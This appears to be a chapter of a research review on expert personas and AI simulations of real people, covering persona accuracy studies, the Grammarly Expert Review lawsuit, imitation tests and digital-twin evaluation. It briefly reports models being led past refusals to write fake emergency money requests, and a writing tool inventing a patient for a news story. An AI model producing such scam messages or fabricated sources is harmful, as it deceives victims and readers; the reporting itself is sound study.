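The experts who improved that AI judge gave it guidance on how to rate sources. Most prompts that invoke an expert give the model far less. They open with "You are a mathematician" or a well-known name, then ask the question.

Calling a model an expert mathematician can change how likely it is to give each answer, but the label adds no mathematical knowledge. At best, it makes the model more likely to use something it has already learned, or to lay out the answer as a mathematician would. Calling a model a leading tax adviser won't give it knowledge of a tax rule introduced after its training data was collected.

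### Telling a model to be an expert

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested 12 personas on six models. Eight were experts, such as a mathematician and a software engineer, and four described a way of behaving, such as acting as a safety monitor. Each persona came in three lengths, from a label of about 5 tokens to a description of about 150.

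MMLU, a test of about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects, measured factual knowledge. In the best-known result, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the label alone and 66.3% with the long description.

Those figures probably describe one model, Qwen2.5 7B, which scored 71.7% without a persona in the full results. They can't be an average over all six models. The paper gives full results for five of them, which average 61.1% without a persona, and even a perfect score from the sixth would raise the average only to 67.6%.

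The table shows MMLU accuracy for the five models. For the middle column, the researchers chose a persona for each of four broad fields. The last column averages over all 12 personas, including a storyteller and the safety monitor. The two R1 models are small models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning.

| Model | No persona | Persona chosen for the field | Average of all 12 personas |
|---|---|---|---|
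| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| R1 Llama 8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1 Qwen 7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

Personas lowered every model's score, by 1.4 to 22 points. A random role did about as much harm as one relevant to the question, since the last two columns are never more than three points apart.

The drop may have little to do with expertise. Hu and colleagues had no expert for two of the four fields, social sciences and "other", so they used a description of a very helpful assistant instead. That description cut Llama's accuracy in social sciences from 77.3% to 21.8%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the prompt probably disrupted how the model picked a letter rather than its knowledge of the subject. In these results, the science and humanities experts did not change Qwen2.5's accuracy, and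 the entire loss came from the two fields with the helpful assistant. (Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers report losses in all four fields, which is hard to reconcile with this.) Llama also lost 4.4 points when the researchers removed its standard system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation, without adding a persona.

The scoring method may have made such accidents more likely. The researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D as the next token, without having the model write out an answer. The experiment is good evidence that extra text before a factual question can lower a small model's score, but weaker evidence that calling the model an expert does so.

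Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts a model into an instruction-following mode, which interferes with recalling facts. They didn't test this mechanism directly, but it fits their results. The models most heavily trained to follow system prompts lost the most accuracy and also responded most strongly to the safety monitor, which made them refuse harmful requests more often.

### The mathematician who couldn't count dice

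In one question that required a written answer, Hu and colleagues asked Mistral 7B for the probability that two dice will add up to at least 3. There are 36 equally likely outcomes, and only a pair of ones adds up to less than 3, so the probability is 35/36, or about 97%. Without a persona, Mistral gave this answer with the same reasoning. They also tested it with a mathematician persona, the long version of which describes someone who double-checks every arithmetic operation. With the mathematician persona, Mistral wrote that 3 + 6 = 9 outcomes add up to less than 3, which would make the probability 27/36, or 75%.

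This example comes from the model whose marks fell most. Across the ten maths questions in this test, Mistral's average mark fell from 9.05 out of 10 to 6.10 with the expert persona. Qwen2.5's fell only from 8.50 to 8.35, and Llama's from 7.22 to 7.05.

The dice question comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part tasks in eight categories. Another language model marked the answers. Long expert personas raised marks by 0.65 for extracting information from a text and by 0.60 for science, with smaller gains in writing, role-play and reasoning. They lowered marks for coding by 0.65.

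One of the writing tasks was an email asking a supervisor for feedback on a financial report. Without a persona, Qwen2.5 wrote a short, plain request and got 7 out of 10. Given the persona of a professional writer, it added a subject line, a courteous opening and a numbered list of points to comment on, and got 9. The second email is better, but writing it required no more knowledge of finance. Hu and colleagues similarly say that the science persona added no facts but produced the kind of structure the judge expected.

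Each category has only ten questions, so many of these changes could be due to chance. For Qwen2.5's coding mark with the expert persona, the paper gives a margin of plus or minus one point, which is larger than the reported loss. Llama's extraction mark rose from 5.55 to 7.20 with the expert persona, but Mistral's marks fell in all eight categories, including writing and extraction.

### When the label seems to help

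An earlier study appears to support expert personas. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave seven models 162 personas, covering occupations, nationalities, beliefs and a few real politicians. They also tested 30 versions of "helpful assistant" and a prompt with no persona, making 193 prompts to rank. They report that expert personas beat the no-persona prompt in three of four subject groups on MMLU.

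That count uses the best expert in each group. The table shows the ranks, where 1 is the most accurate of the 193.

| Subject | No persona | Matching experts, average | Best matching expert | Number of matching experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Computer science | 22 | 22.7 | 5 | 3 |
| Psychology | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Health | 1 | 58.6 | 4 | 11 |

Someone choosing a persona in advance wouldn't know which would do best. On average, only the psychologist beat the plain prompt. The health experts did much worse than no persona, though the 11 included a veterinarian and an optometrist, who might reasonably not know the answers to some of the questions. Ranks also don't show how large a difference is, so first place could be only a fraction of a point ahead of fourth.

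Expert personas ranked higher on their own subjects than on others. The psychologist came 1st in psychology, 20th across the social sciences and 56th on the whole test, where no persona came 1st. A label can evidently steer a model toward relevant knowledge, or at least away from some irrelevant mistakes. But labels unrelated to expertise also helped. On a test of common misconceptions, an atheist persona was among the ten most accurate in all seven models, presumably because the models had learned to associate atheists with scepticism.

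When Hu and colleagues gave MT-Bench to the two R1 reasoning models, every persona raised the average marks for reasoning, coding and science, the subjects that dominated the models' extra training. R1 Qwen's coding mark rose from 5.10 to 6.55 with the matching expert and to 6.33 on average across all 12 personas. Hu and colleagues think the added text itself prompts more of the reasoning these models had practised. But both models scored lower on MMLU with personas, and R1 Qwen's average mark across all eight MT-Bench categories fell slightly.

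These results conflict less than the papers' summaries suggest. In both studies, a typical expert persona did not reliably improve factual accuracy over a plain prompt. A label can still improve an answer's format or tone, and occasionally its accuracy in a narrow subject. Earlier papers that reported larger benefits or none probably differed in how much their tasks depended on presentation, and in whether they reported results for the best persona or the average one.

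Hu and colleagues used this division to build a system called PRISM. They had a model answer questions with and without personas, kept the persona answers that it judged better, and fine-tuned a small add-on to produce similar answers without a persona prompt. A switch turned the add-on on or off for each question. For Qwen2.5, the add-on was used for about 6% of MMLU questions and roughly three quarters of harmful requests. MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%, and the average MT-Bench score rose from 7.56 to 7.76. The improvement is small, but it indicates that a model can get most of a persona's benefits without losing accuracy.

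All of these models are old. The seven that Luz de Araujo and Roth tested date from late 2023 and early 2024. The newest of the six in Hu and colleagues' experiment came out in January 2025, and most of the six have only 7 or 8 billion weights. Current models could be less sensitive to labels. GPT-4 was the strongest model in the 2024 study, and its best and worst personas were only 4.6 points apart when averaged over three tests, compared with 20.8 for GPT-3.5. But developers have also trained newer models to follow system prompts more closely, which went with larger effects in Hu and colleagues' results. The exact percentages aren't a reliable guide to a model from late 2026, but a job title contains no knowledge of the job, however new the model is.

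### Stated confidence

A label can also change how confident a model appears. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, gave Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, ten at a time. Each model answered as itself, as an expert in the subject, as a layman and as a randomly chosen person. In a separate prompt, it estimated how many of the ten answers would be right.

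The researchers borrowed their measure from psychology:

overplacement = (C_P − A_P) − (C_S − A_S)

Here C is the estimated score, A is the actual score, P is the persona, and S is the model answering as itself. Suppose a model gets six questions right in each role, but estimates seven for itself and nine for the expert. Its overplacement of the expert is (9 − 6) − (7 − 6) = 2 questions. When accuracy is the same in both roles, the formula reduces to the difference between the two estimates.

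All three models' scores for stated confidence were positive with expert labels and negative with layman labels, but their accuracy stayed about the same.

This is a little less damning than it sounds, because of how the researchers worded the question. They asked for the answers with "You are a" followed by the role, but asked about confidence in the third person, describing "A" as an expert in the subject. An actual physicist would get more physics questions right than a layman, so a high estimate for A is sensible, but it is a mistake to treat it as an estimate of the model's own performance while it plays a physicist.

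A second experiment avoids this problem. The models took on a race, gender and age group and estimated how many questions "you" could answer. Accuracy again hardly changed. Llama and Claude gave lower estimates for women than for men, and lower ones for people aged 18–24 or over 55 than for those in between. GPT-4o's estimates were nearly the same for everyone. The label can therefore affect confidence even when the question is in the second person, though not equally in every model.

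Even without a persona, the way a question is asked can affect the confidence a model reports. When GPT-4o answered 100 difficult factual questions and rated its confidence together, it got 31% right and gave an average confidence of 87%. When Xu, Wen and colleagues asked separately how many it could answer, its average estimate was 25%, and it got 36% right. If a simulated professor reports being 90% sure, that figure may depend as much on the title and the wording of the prompt as on the chance that the answer is right.

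*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) suggests that a model's confidence also depends on whose answer it is rating. Researchers asked models how confident they were in each of the four options to a multiple-choice question. Only one option can be right, so the figures should add up to 100%. They added up to between about 135% and 243% when the prompt presented each option as the user's answer, and to between 198% and 315% when it presented the option as the model's own. The experiment didn't involve experts or laymen, but a simulation normally answers in the first person, so a tester who asks it to rate its answers is probably getting the more inflated ratings.

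### Grammarly's borrowed experts

A real person's name could add more to a model's answers than a job title does if the training text covers that person well. But the model may also give the same advice it would have given without the name, now attributed to a famous person.

Grammarly, a writing tool with tens of millions of users, put real people's names on its advice in a feature called Expert Review. The fullest description of what users saw comes from the journalist Julia Angwin's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against Grammarly's owner, Superhuman. It is one side's account, though press reports agree with its outline. According to the complaint, Grammarly launched the feature for paying customers in August 2025. A user who submitted a draft saw a message that the software was finding experts to review it, then "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin" and a summary of her career. Comments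 under her name appeared next to passages in the draft, with advice such as "Lead with personal stake". Clicking a comment opened a longer suggestion, which Grammarly described as "inspired" by her, and a button inserted sample text.

The other experts included Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and the late feminist author bell hooks. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* adds Steven Pinker and lesser-known academics. The software evidently chose experts to suit the topic. Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* quotes Kaitlyn Tiffany of *The Atlantic*, who pasted in many of her own articles hoping to get the simulation of herself but kept getting other writers.

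Grammarly said in its defence that it had never claimed the experts took part. In a disclaimer, it described the references to them as informational and denied any affiliation or endorsement. Gizmodo reported that the company called the experts "inspiration". A commenter on Language Log reasonably argued in the company's favour that "inspired by" is a conventional way to signal that a product is unauthorised. Another replied that Grammarly had attached specific advice to specific people. A reader who sees a name beside a comment in the margin could easily think that person wrote it, since shared documents normally show commenters' names this way.

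None of this shows whether the advice was good, and Angwin thought it was bad. LegalReader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over "Expert Review" AI Feature* (2026) quotes her saying the edits were "making the sentences worse, more complex". Angwin's newsletter post *Why I'm suing Grammarly* (2026) gives a more serious example. Under her name, Grammarly suggested replacing the first sentence of a draft news article about hospital websites sending sensitive health information to Facebook with a story about a patient called Laura, whom the software had made up.

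The passage that Angwin quotes doesn't mark Laura as a placeholder for the reporter to replace with a real patient, and the button would have pasted the passage straight into the article. Inventing a source is bad advice for any reporter. By Angwin's account, it is also nothing like what she would suggest, so it fails as a simulation of her.

Much of the other advice was generic. Angwin calls "sharpen the opening for instant reader urgency" anodyne, and an unnamed editor could have written it. Testing whether her name contributed anything would require running the same drafts through the tool without it, or with Stephen King's name instead. The complaint alleges that Grammarly analysed her published work to decide what she would advise. If so, the tool had more than a label to work with, and fine-tuning on an author's books can reproduce much of their style. But Grammarly cites no test, in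 the disclaimer or its quoted replies to critics, of whether the edits resembled Angwin's or improved anyone's writing. The evidence against the tool is also thin, since it consists of a few edits chosen by the person suing the company.

Superhuman withdrew Expert Review on 11 March 2026, the day Angwin filed her lawsuit. Its chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, said the company would rethink the feature to give experts "real control over how they want to be represented". He also said the legal claims were without merit and the company would fight them.

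A verdict may not address the quality of the advice, because Angwin's claims rest on New York and California laws against using people's names commercially without their consent. The complaint does object that she may disagree with the advice, but either side could win regardless of how good the edits were. She is seeking to represent everyone whose name the tool used. The case went to Judge John G. Koeltl in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. As of June 2026, Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) listed no coverage after the original filing, so her claims were still allegations.

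### Simulated chief executives

Consent is less of a problem when a company simulates its own boss. Examples are the "Jeremy Allaire skill" at Circle, a digital currency company, and Meta's simulated Mark Zuckerberg. In software for AI agents, a "skill" is a set of instructions that an agent can load, so the word doesn't imply that anyone has measured how much of Allaire's ability the instructions capture.

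An executive's approval of their own simulation doesn't show that it is competent. The closest evidence so far is the study of simulated chief financial officers, which tested predictions of their survey answers rather than the quality of their decisions. Advice on an acquisition would be a harder test, particularly if the real executive would have read confidential documents or called someone before deciding. Employees may follow the simulation's advice whether or not it is good, because it carries the name of the person who runs the company. This is a separate issue from whether they can tell the simulation's answers from the executive's own.

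## What it shows when people cannot tell the copy from the original

Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) ran one of the first careful tests of whether experts can tell a simulated person's answers from the real ones. In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, they fine-tuned GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful model, on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher known for his work on consciousness and free will. Dennett, who had supplied the texts, wrote short answers to ten questions on subjects such as free will, God and animal suffering. The model answered each question four times. The researchers discarded answers that were too short and trimmed the rest to about the length of Dennett's, but did not select answers for quality.

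Judges saw all five answers to a question and picked the one they thought was Dennett's, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. They also rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how much it resembled something Dennett might say. The paid participants, most of whom had never heard of him, instead rated how much each answer resembled something "a real human philosopher" might say.

| Judges | Picked Dennett's answer | Average rating, Dennett | Average rating, model |
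|---|---|---|---|
| 25 experts on Dennett | 51% | 3.73 | 2.34 |
| 302 readers of a philosophy blog | 48% | 3.60 | 2.65 |
| 98 paid online participants | 24% | 3.11 | 3.08 |

The researchers had expected the experts to get at least 80% right. Still, 51% is better than it looks, because the experts chose Dennett's answer about four times as often as they chose the average machine answer (12%). If those odds held in a choice between two answers, the experts would be right about 80% of the time.

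Some of the experts' success had little to do with philosophy. Two questions were about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor. Dennett called them "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model nearly always used their surnames. Experts scored 80% and 76% on those two questions and averaged 44% on the other eight.

Asked whether we could build a robot with beliefs, Dennett wrote that today's smart machines don't have any, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Only five experts recognized this answer as his. Eleven picked a machine answer that said some existing robots already have beliefs, the opposite of what Dennett had written. They had a reason to pick it, because some of his early work seems to allow that machines can have beliefs. Dennett later said he wished he had added a sentence granting that chess computers are agents of a very limited sort.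 The experts were comparing each answer with their idea of Dennett, and on this question the model's answer fitted that idea better than his own did.

On free will, the most popular answer also came from the model. It described the question as huge and complex and noted that there are different types of freedom. Those claims are hard to get wrong, so an answer can evidently pass as the person's own by claiming very little.

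The model's answers were also inconsistent. One attributed beliefs to existing robots, while another described building a robot with beliefs as very difficult and claimed not to know of anyone working on it. A student who asked twice could have received conflicting accounts of Dennett's views, and the paid participants wouldn't have noticed much wrong with either. They gave 3.59 to a machine answer about consciousness as one of the universe's "great unmeasured forces", higher than their average for Dennett himself, while the experts gave it 1.20.

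Schwitzgebel and colleagues treat the experts' difficulty as a sign that the model's text was often very good, but they don't credit the model with any philosophical ability. In their view, it has no opinions about consciousness, God or animal suffering, and its answers did not reliably represent Dennett's. They also stress that this was not a Turing test, in which a judge questions a person and a machine in writing and tries to tell which is which. They assume that experts who could ask follow-up questions would have reliably picked out the real Dennett.

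### Friends as judges

Wellyanto and colleagues built the Personal Imitation Game, a version of the Turing test for particular people. A judge chats by text with two players for up to ten minutes. One is the target, who behaves normally, and the other tries to pass as the target. The judge then says which is which.

The first players were ten groups of three people who knew each other well. The judges picked the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds, which isn't reliably better than tossing a coin. Even the judges who got it wrong were 72% confident on average. So people can often pass as a friend for ten minutes, presumably without acquiring any of the friend's knowledge or skills. Any claim about a machine that passes should take this into account.

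The AI in this study imitated the paper's lead author. It ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, with a prompt containing his personality test results, a description of his writing habits and a 2,400-word autobiography. For each reply, it also retrieved 50 passages from an archive of 434,085 messages. Twenty of his friends took part, and nobody told them in advance that an AI was involved.

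| Players in the chat | Judge's choice | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Target and a human impersonator | Target in 17 of 30 rounds (57%) | 39–73% |
| AI and a friend imitating the author | AI in 7 of 10 rounds (70%) | 40–89% |
| The author and the AI | Author in 13 of 20 rounds (65%) | 43–82% |

None of the three results is distinguishable from chance, so Wellyanto and colleagues only hypothesize that the AI imitates the author better than his friends do, but not quite as well as he plays himself. Ten tosses of a fair coin split 7–3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. To meet the usual statistical standard, the judges would have had to agree in 9 of the 10 rounds, or 15 of the 20.

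A result that doesn't differ from chance also doesn't show that the AI is indistinguishable from the author. The interval for the last row extends to 82%, so friends may be able to spot the copy about four times out of five. If their true rate is 65%, a study with 20 rounds has only about a one in four chance of detecting that they do better than guessing. Detecting this reliably would take about 85 rounds.

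More rounds wouldn't fix some of the test's problems. When the author played against the AI, he was typing in two chats at once, while a separate copy of the AI handled each. The judges had also already read the AI's messages in an earlier round. There was no comparison with an AI that lacked the message archive, and Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt alone might account for much of the result.

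The study is more useful for understanding how people recognise one another. After the all-human games, the researchers interviewed the players and sorted the clues they mentioned into twelve types. Most groups relied on word choice, typing habits such as odd spellings and emojis, how conscientious the player seemed, and how outgoing. They rarely mentioned values or preferences. None of the types concerned the quality of a player's ideas, even though the players' task was to work out how to defuse a bomb or get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper.

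The game partly explains this. Its rules discouraged personal questions, and a scenario about rescuing an elephant doesn't bring out many political opinions. The researchers also didn't check which clues led to correct guesses. But if people can decide without considering what their friend believes, a copy could get the friend's beliefs wrong and still pass.

When friends noticed something odd about the AI, it was often exaggeration, such as too many emojis or a greeting that appeared three times in the same format. One friend called the AI's player incompetent and got no reaction, when the author would have pushed back. The imitation Dennett also tended to exaggerate. Per thousand words, its answers contained about 38 different five-word phrases that also appear in Dennett's published work, compared with 24 in his own answers.

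### What the judge knows about the person

Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *IMPersona*, with 12 people to imitate and 114 judges who knew them, including friends and family. After chatting for three minutes, judges said whether they had been talking to the person or to an AI. All but one of the models in the table had a memory system that looked up summaries of the person's past conversations.

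| | Judged to be the real person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 5% |
| o1, prompted | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 500 examples | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the full message history, no memory | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the full message history | 44% |
| The real person | 71% |

Real people convinced their own acquaintances only 71% of the time, so 44% should be compared with that figure. The order of the models in the table matters more here, because it is nearly the reverse of their order by ability. OpenAI's o1, a model trained specifically to reason through hard problems, was far more capable than the small Llama model in almost any subject, yet it passed less than a third as often. The prompted models tended to be too polished and too enthusiastic.

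Judges were better at spotting the AI if they texted with the person often or had experience with AI. How close they were to the person didn't predict whether they would spot it, and a sibling who seldom texted was fairly easy to fool. The most reliable way to expose a model was to ask about something current, such as the recent Super Bowl halftime show or where the person was at that moment. Those questions work on any model without live information, however well it imitates the person.

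The memory system made Llama more convincing on personal topics, raising its rating from 3.50 to 4.17 on a seven-point scale. On general topics, the rating fell from 3.48 to 3.19. Shi and colleagues found that the models sometimes forced remembered details into conversations where they didn't belong.

Guo and colleagues compared judges who knew the person with judges who didn't. The volunteer who supplied their ten-year message archive answered 60 questions, half of them small talk and half about his opinions and preferences. Judges ranked his real answers alongside five simulated ones. Seven judges had been his friends for at least three years, and the other five were strangers who had a short profile of his work, education and demographics.

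The friends put his real answers first more often than any simulation's. The strangers preferred a simulation that looked up his past messages but had no fine-tuning, and it beat his real answers by a wide statistical margin. His friends found that type of simulation among the least convincing. Strangers could judge only whether an answer sounded like something a man with his profile might write, and his real answers apparently weren't the best match for that profile.

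When the volunteer's friends judged the replies, a fine-tuned model that also retrieved old messages beat retrieval alone in 69% of comparisons and fine-tuning alone in 61%. Fine-tuning mainly helped with small talk, where tone and brevity count, while retrieval and memory helped more with opinions. This fits the distinction in Du and colleagues' *TwinVoice* between how people say things and what they say. For example, when asked whether he preferred big or small cities, the volunteer chose big ones. The model with only fine-tuning gave a suitably casual reply that didn't answer the question, while a model with fine-tuning and memory replied that small cities were too slow.

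Retrieval doesn't guarantee the right opinion. Asked about favourite films, the fine-tuned version named mysteries and science fiction, the retrieval version named action and fantasy, and the combined version named mostly science fiction. Guo and colleagues treat the retrieved details as evidence of grounding but don't report the volunteer's answer. The study also had only one volunteer and twelve judges, and its very small p-values come from treating each judge's many rankings as independent.

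### When people think the boss wrote it

In *The Wade Test* (2024), Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand trained an AI on a chief executive's past communications and asked employees of the firm to tell its answers from the executive's. The employees identified the AI's answers correctly 59% of the time, somewhat better than chance.

Employees also found an answer less helpful when they believed an AI had written it, whether or not one had. They may have just assumed that answers they disliked came from the AI. But in a second study, a general audience rated public statements by several chief executives and AI imitations of them, and an AI label lowered the ratings regardless of who had written the text.

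A simulated boss that passes for the real one gets better ratings than it would if people knew it was a simulation. Ratings of helpfulness are therefore a poor measure of competence unless the raters have no idea whether the boss or the simulation wrote each answer. Companies also have an incentive to hide the simulation, since disclosing it would make the same answers seem worse.

### Talking like someone and judging like them

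Some dating platforms already have users' digital twins talk to each other to estimate whether the users would get along. For this to work, a twin has to hold a realistic conversation and then form the impression its owner would have formed. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested these two abilities separately.

The researchers used 1,656 video calls between strangers, who afterwards rated how much they liked each other from 1 to 7. They picked 355 of the calls and built a twin of each of the 710 people in them, using only other calls by the same person. Each twin's prompt contained basic demographics, personality scores and three excerpts of the person's speech. Every pair of twins then had four simulated first conversations, and after each one both twins privately rated their partner.

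The twins' average rating of each other had a rank correlation of 0.277 with the two real people's average rating. When the same model read the transcript of the real call instead, the correlation was 0.321, so the simulated conversations preserved most of what the model could detect in real ones. Giving it another pair's simulated conversation reduced the correlation to about zero. A statistical formula based on questionnaires and people's ratings of earlier partners had a slightly higher correlation, 0.330, but the simulated conversations contained some information that the formula missed.

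They may not do so in other settings. In a pilot with negotiations, the model's judgments correlated with how much people liked each other at 0.523 when based on real transcripts, but only at 0.159 when based on simulated ones. A statistical formula reached 0.227.

A pair's average rating also hides which person liked the other more. In pairs where the two differed, the twins correctly identified that person only 53–54% of the time, which is consistent with guessing. Predictions based on how generously each person had rated earlier partners were right 56% of the time. The twins also gave much lower ratings than their owners, averaging 4.3 to 4.5 compared with 6.0.

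Telling a twin its owner's average past rating raised its scores to 5.7. But the twin relied on that number instead of weighing it against the conversation. When the researchers gave it someone else's average, the correlation between its scores and its owner's ratings fell to 0.005.

Ye and colleagues also tried to make the twins sound more like their owners, by fine-tuning the model on people's speech and by adjusting its internal activity separately for each person. This didn't improve predictions in the test they had planned in advance, and in a later, exploratory round it made them clearly worse, with the correlation falling from 0.277 to 0.094. That isn't a fair test of a good imitation, because the altered twins repeated whole sentences in 69% of their calls, compared with 6% for the plain twins and none for real speakers. The experiment shows only that two common ways of personalising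 a model's speech didn't improve its predictions.

Learning from people's past judgments worked better. The researchers trained a small statistical model on 574 other real calls to predict people's ratings from the twin's answers about a conversation (such as whether it would talk to the partner again), its owner's questionnaire, and its owner's past ratings. When they applied the model to the simulated conversations, the correlation for pairs rose to 0.378. The model was right about who liked whom more in about 61% of cases, but it did equally well on that question without the twin's answers, using only the questionnaire and the record of how generously the owner usually rates people.

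### What passing and failing establish

A pass shows that particular judges asked particular questions and noticed nothing they thought was out of character. That is enough for a fraudster, because a victim who believes a message is from their daughter may send money without testing what else the copy can do. Shi and colleagues got every model they tested to write messages that invented an emergency and asked for money, although many of the models refused a direct request. Fine-tuning a small model on someone's messages cost less than $5.

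For most other purposes, how much a pass shows depends on what the judge knows and asks. Suppose Ruth Calder's sister chats with the simulated tax adviser about Christmas and takes it for Ruth. The simulation has probably captured Calder's manner. If a colleague of ten years asks it how to handle a doubtful expense and is equally convinced, that is some evidence that it shares Calder's caution. But neither has found out whether the simulation's advice is correct, since the colleague could be just as convinced if it repeated one of Calder's mistakes.

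Most people who consult a simulated expert know less than either of these judges. They are in much the same position as the strangers who preferred a simulation to the real man, and they may also mistake style for ability, as the crowd workers did with imitations of ChatGPT.

Failing the test is no more conclusive than passing it. Judges caught copies because they wrote "Fodor" instead of "Jerry", overused emojis or had not seen the Super Bowl, none of which makes advice worse. A copy can even fail because it has information the original lacks, as Calder's might if it told her colleague that the relief had ended. A failure shows something about the copy's attitudes or knowledge only when the judge can point to the opinion or fact that gave it away. To find out whether the answers are correct, someone has to grade them without knowing who wrote them.

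## Tests that separate real from performed competence

The value of blind grading depends on the questions. If a model's pre-training data included a question and its answer, the model can reply perfectly without using the person's records. Ruling out other explanations for a good score requires other tests, each with its own gaps.

### Unpublished tasks

A new question keeps the model from repeating a published answer. Peng and colleagues' experiments on the default effect illustrate why this matters. Six hundred people and their digital twins each made two choices, and the researchers randomly varied which option would apply if the participant did nothing. One choice, about organ donation, used the exact wording of a famous 2003 experiment. The other was between a cheap energy supplier and a green one.

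| | Default effect in people | Default effect in twins | Twins that matched their own person's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organ donation, original wording | None detected | Large | 58% |
| Green energy, adapted wording | Large | None detected | 69% |

When donation was the default, 88% of the twins ended up as donors, compared with 61% of the people they simulated, as if the twins were following the published result.

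The contrast between the two tasks is less clear than the paper's main text suggests. The main text describes the energy task as novel, but according to the supplement, the researchers took it from a 2008 experiment and changed the companies' names. A model trained on text reporting the 2008 result might well have recognised the task. The two tasks also cover different subjects, so familiarity isn't the only possible explanation. The twins also predicted individual choices better on the energy task, where they failed to reproduce the effect, than on the task where they reproduced the textbook result.

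Exposure to a famous result doesn't guarantee that twins will reproduce it, either. Researchers have known since 1982 about the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. In another experiment by Peng and colleagues, the people showed this effect but their twins didn't.

Sometimes a model fails to reproduce a human error because it has learned the correct answer. In a classic test of anchoring, people see a high or low number before estimating how many countries there are in Africa, and their estimates shift towards that number. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) found that twins running on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct figure, 54, in 99.95% of cases. The paper suggests replacing real facts with fictional or newly learned ones.

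A cleaner design would give the same people a published experiment, a disguised version of it and a new experiment on the same subject. Even then, a new question rules out only memory of that question. If a tester writes a new case for the simulation of Ruth Calder, the invented tax adviser, but the case depends on a widely documented rule, the base model can answer it from general knowledge. Questions also stop being new once they are published, and later models may have trained on the data that Peng and colleagues released.

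### Someone else's records, or only the name

A tester can check whether a simulation uses anything particular to the person by swapping in somebody else's records and asking the same questions. If the score stays the same, the person's own records weren't contributing anything, but a fall in the score is harder to interpret.

In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) examined this with a small language model that sorted news articles into 15 categories. The model received each article with up to six earlier ones from the same user's history. The researchers then replaced that history in several ways.

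| History given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Other users' articles, chosen to match the user's own in category and content | 78.4% |
| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| None, in a model trained with histories | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

Replacing a user's history with a random user's lowered the score by 10.1 percentage points, but that drop overstates how much the model personalised. A model trained without histories scored only 2.3 points below the model with the user's own, so most of the drop came from the harm done by irrelevant articles. When the researchers replaced the articles with their category names, swapping users still lowered the score by 8.7 points, which means the model was mostly responding to the subject matter.

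The comparison without a history also has to be fair. A model that has learned to rely on histories does worse without one, which made the benefit of a history look like 4.8 points instead of 2.3. Anyone testing a fine-tuned simulation therefore needs a second model trained without the records. For a simulation that works only from a prompt, an empty persona should be enough.

Romanova and colleagues also split the users into two groups and trained on one group at a time. For users in the training data, their own history beat a similar user's by 3.2 points. For new users the advantage was 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. A company that tests its simulations only on customers whose data it trained on could badly overestimate how well they will simulate new customers.

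The result of a swap depends on the material. *PRIME* (2025) tested personalised models on 41 active users of an online forum, replacing each user's profile with those of other users, from very similar to very different. Scores fell on every measure, even with the most similar user's profile.

Researchers' papers reflect expertise more closely than news categories do. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected papers by 217 AI researchers. They gave models a researcher's earlier work and asked how that researcher would approach a problem from a later, different topic. Another model rated from 1 to 5 how similar the answer was to what the researcher had written.

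| | No papers | Another researcher's papers | The researcher's own papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.22 | 2.94 | 3.13 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 3.41 | 3.19 | 3.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 3.48 | 3.27 | 3.42 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.64 | 3.49 | 3.62 |

All four models did better with the researcher's own papers than with someone else's, but slightly better still with no papers at all. A tester who only swapped the papers would have concluded that the models were making good use of each researcher's past work.

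The right replacement for Calder's letters is a set from another cautious adviser who writes to similar clients about similar taxes. Using a wedding planner's letters instead would mostly test whether letters about tax help the simulation answer tax questions.

Giving the model only the person's name tests how much it already associates with them. If the simulation of a famous economist does equally well with just the economist's name, the builder's archive has added nothing measurable. The simulation may still be good, since the model may have read most of the archive in pre-training. For someone as obscure as Calder, the name-only condition is practically an empty persona, although a name can still suggest a person's sex or background. Testers can also keep the records but remove the name to see whether the answers depend on the person's reputation.

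### Grading without knowing the author

Blind grading removes the effect of a famous name and of the prejudice against AI that Choudhury and colleagues measured. A tester mixes answers from the simulation, the person and the base model, removes names and sign-offs, and has experts mark the answers against criteria fixed in advance. Grading by a language model needs to be blind too, because the twins tested by Peng and colleagues let the stated source of an idea affect their ratings of it.

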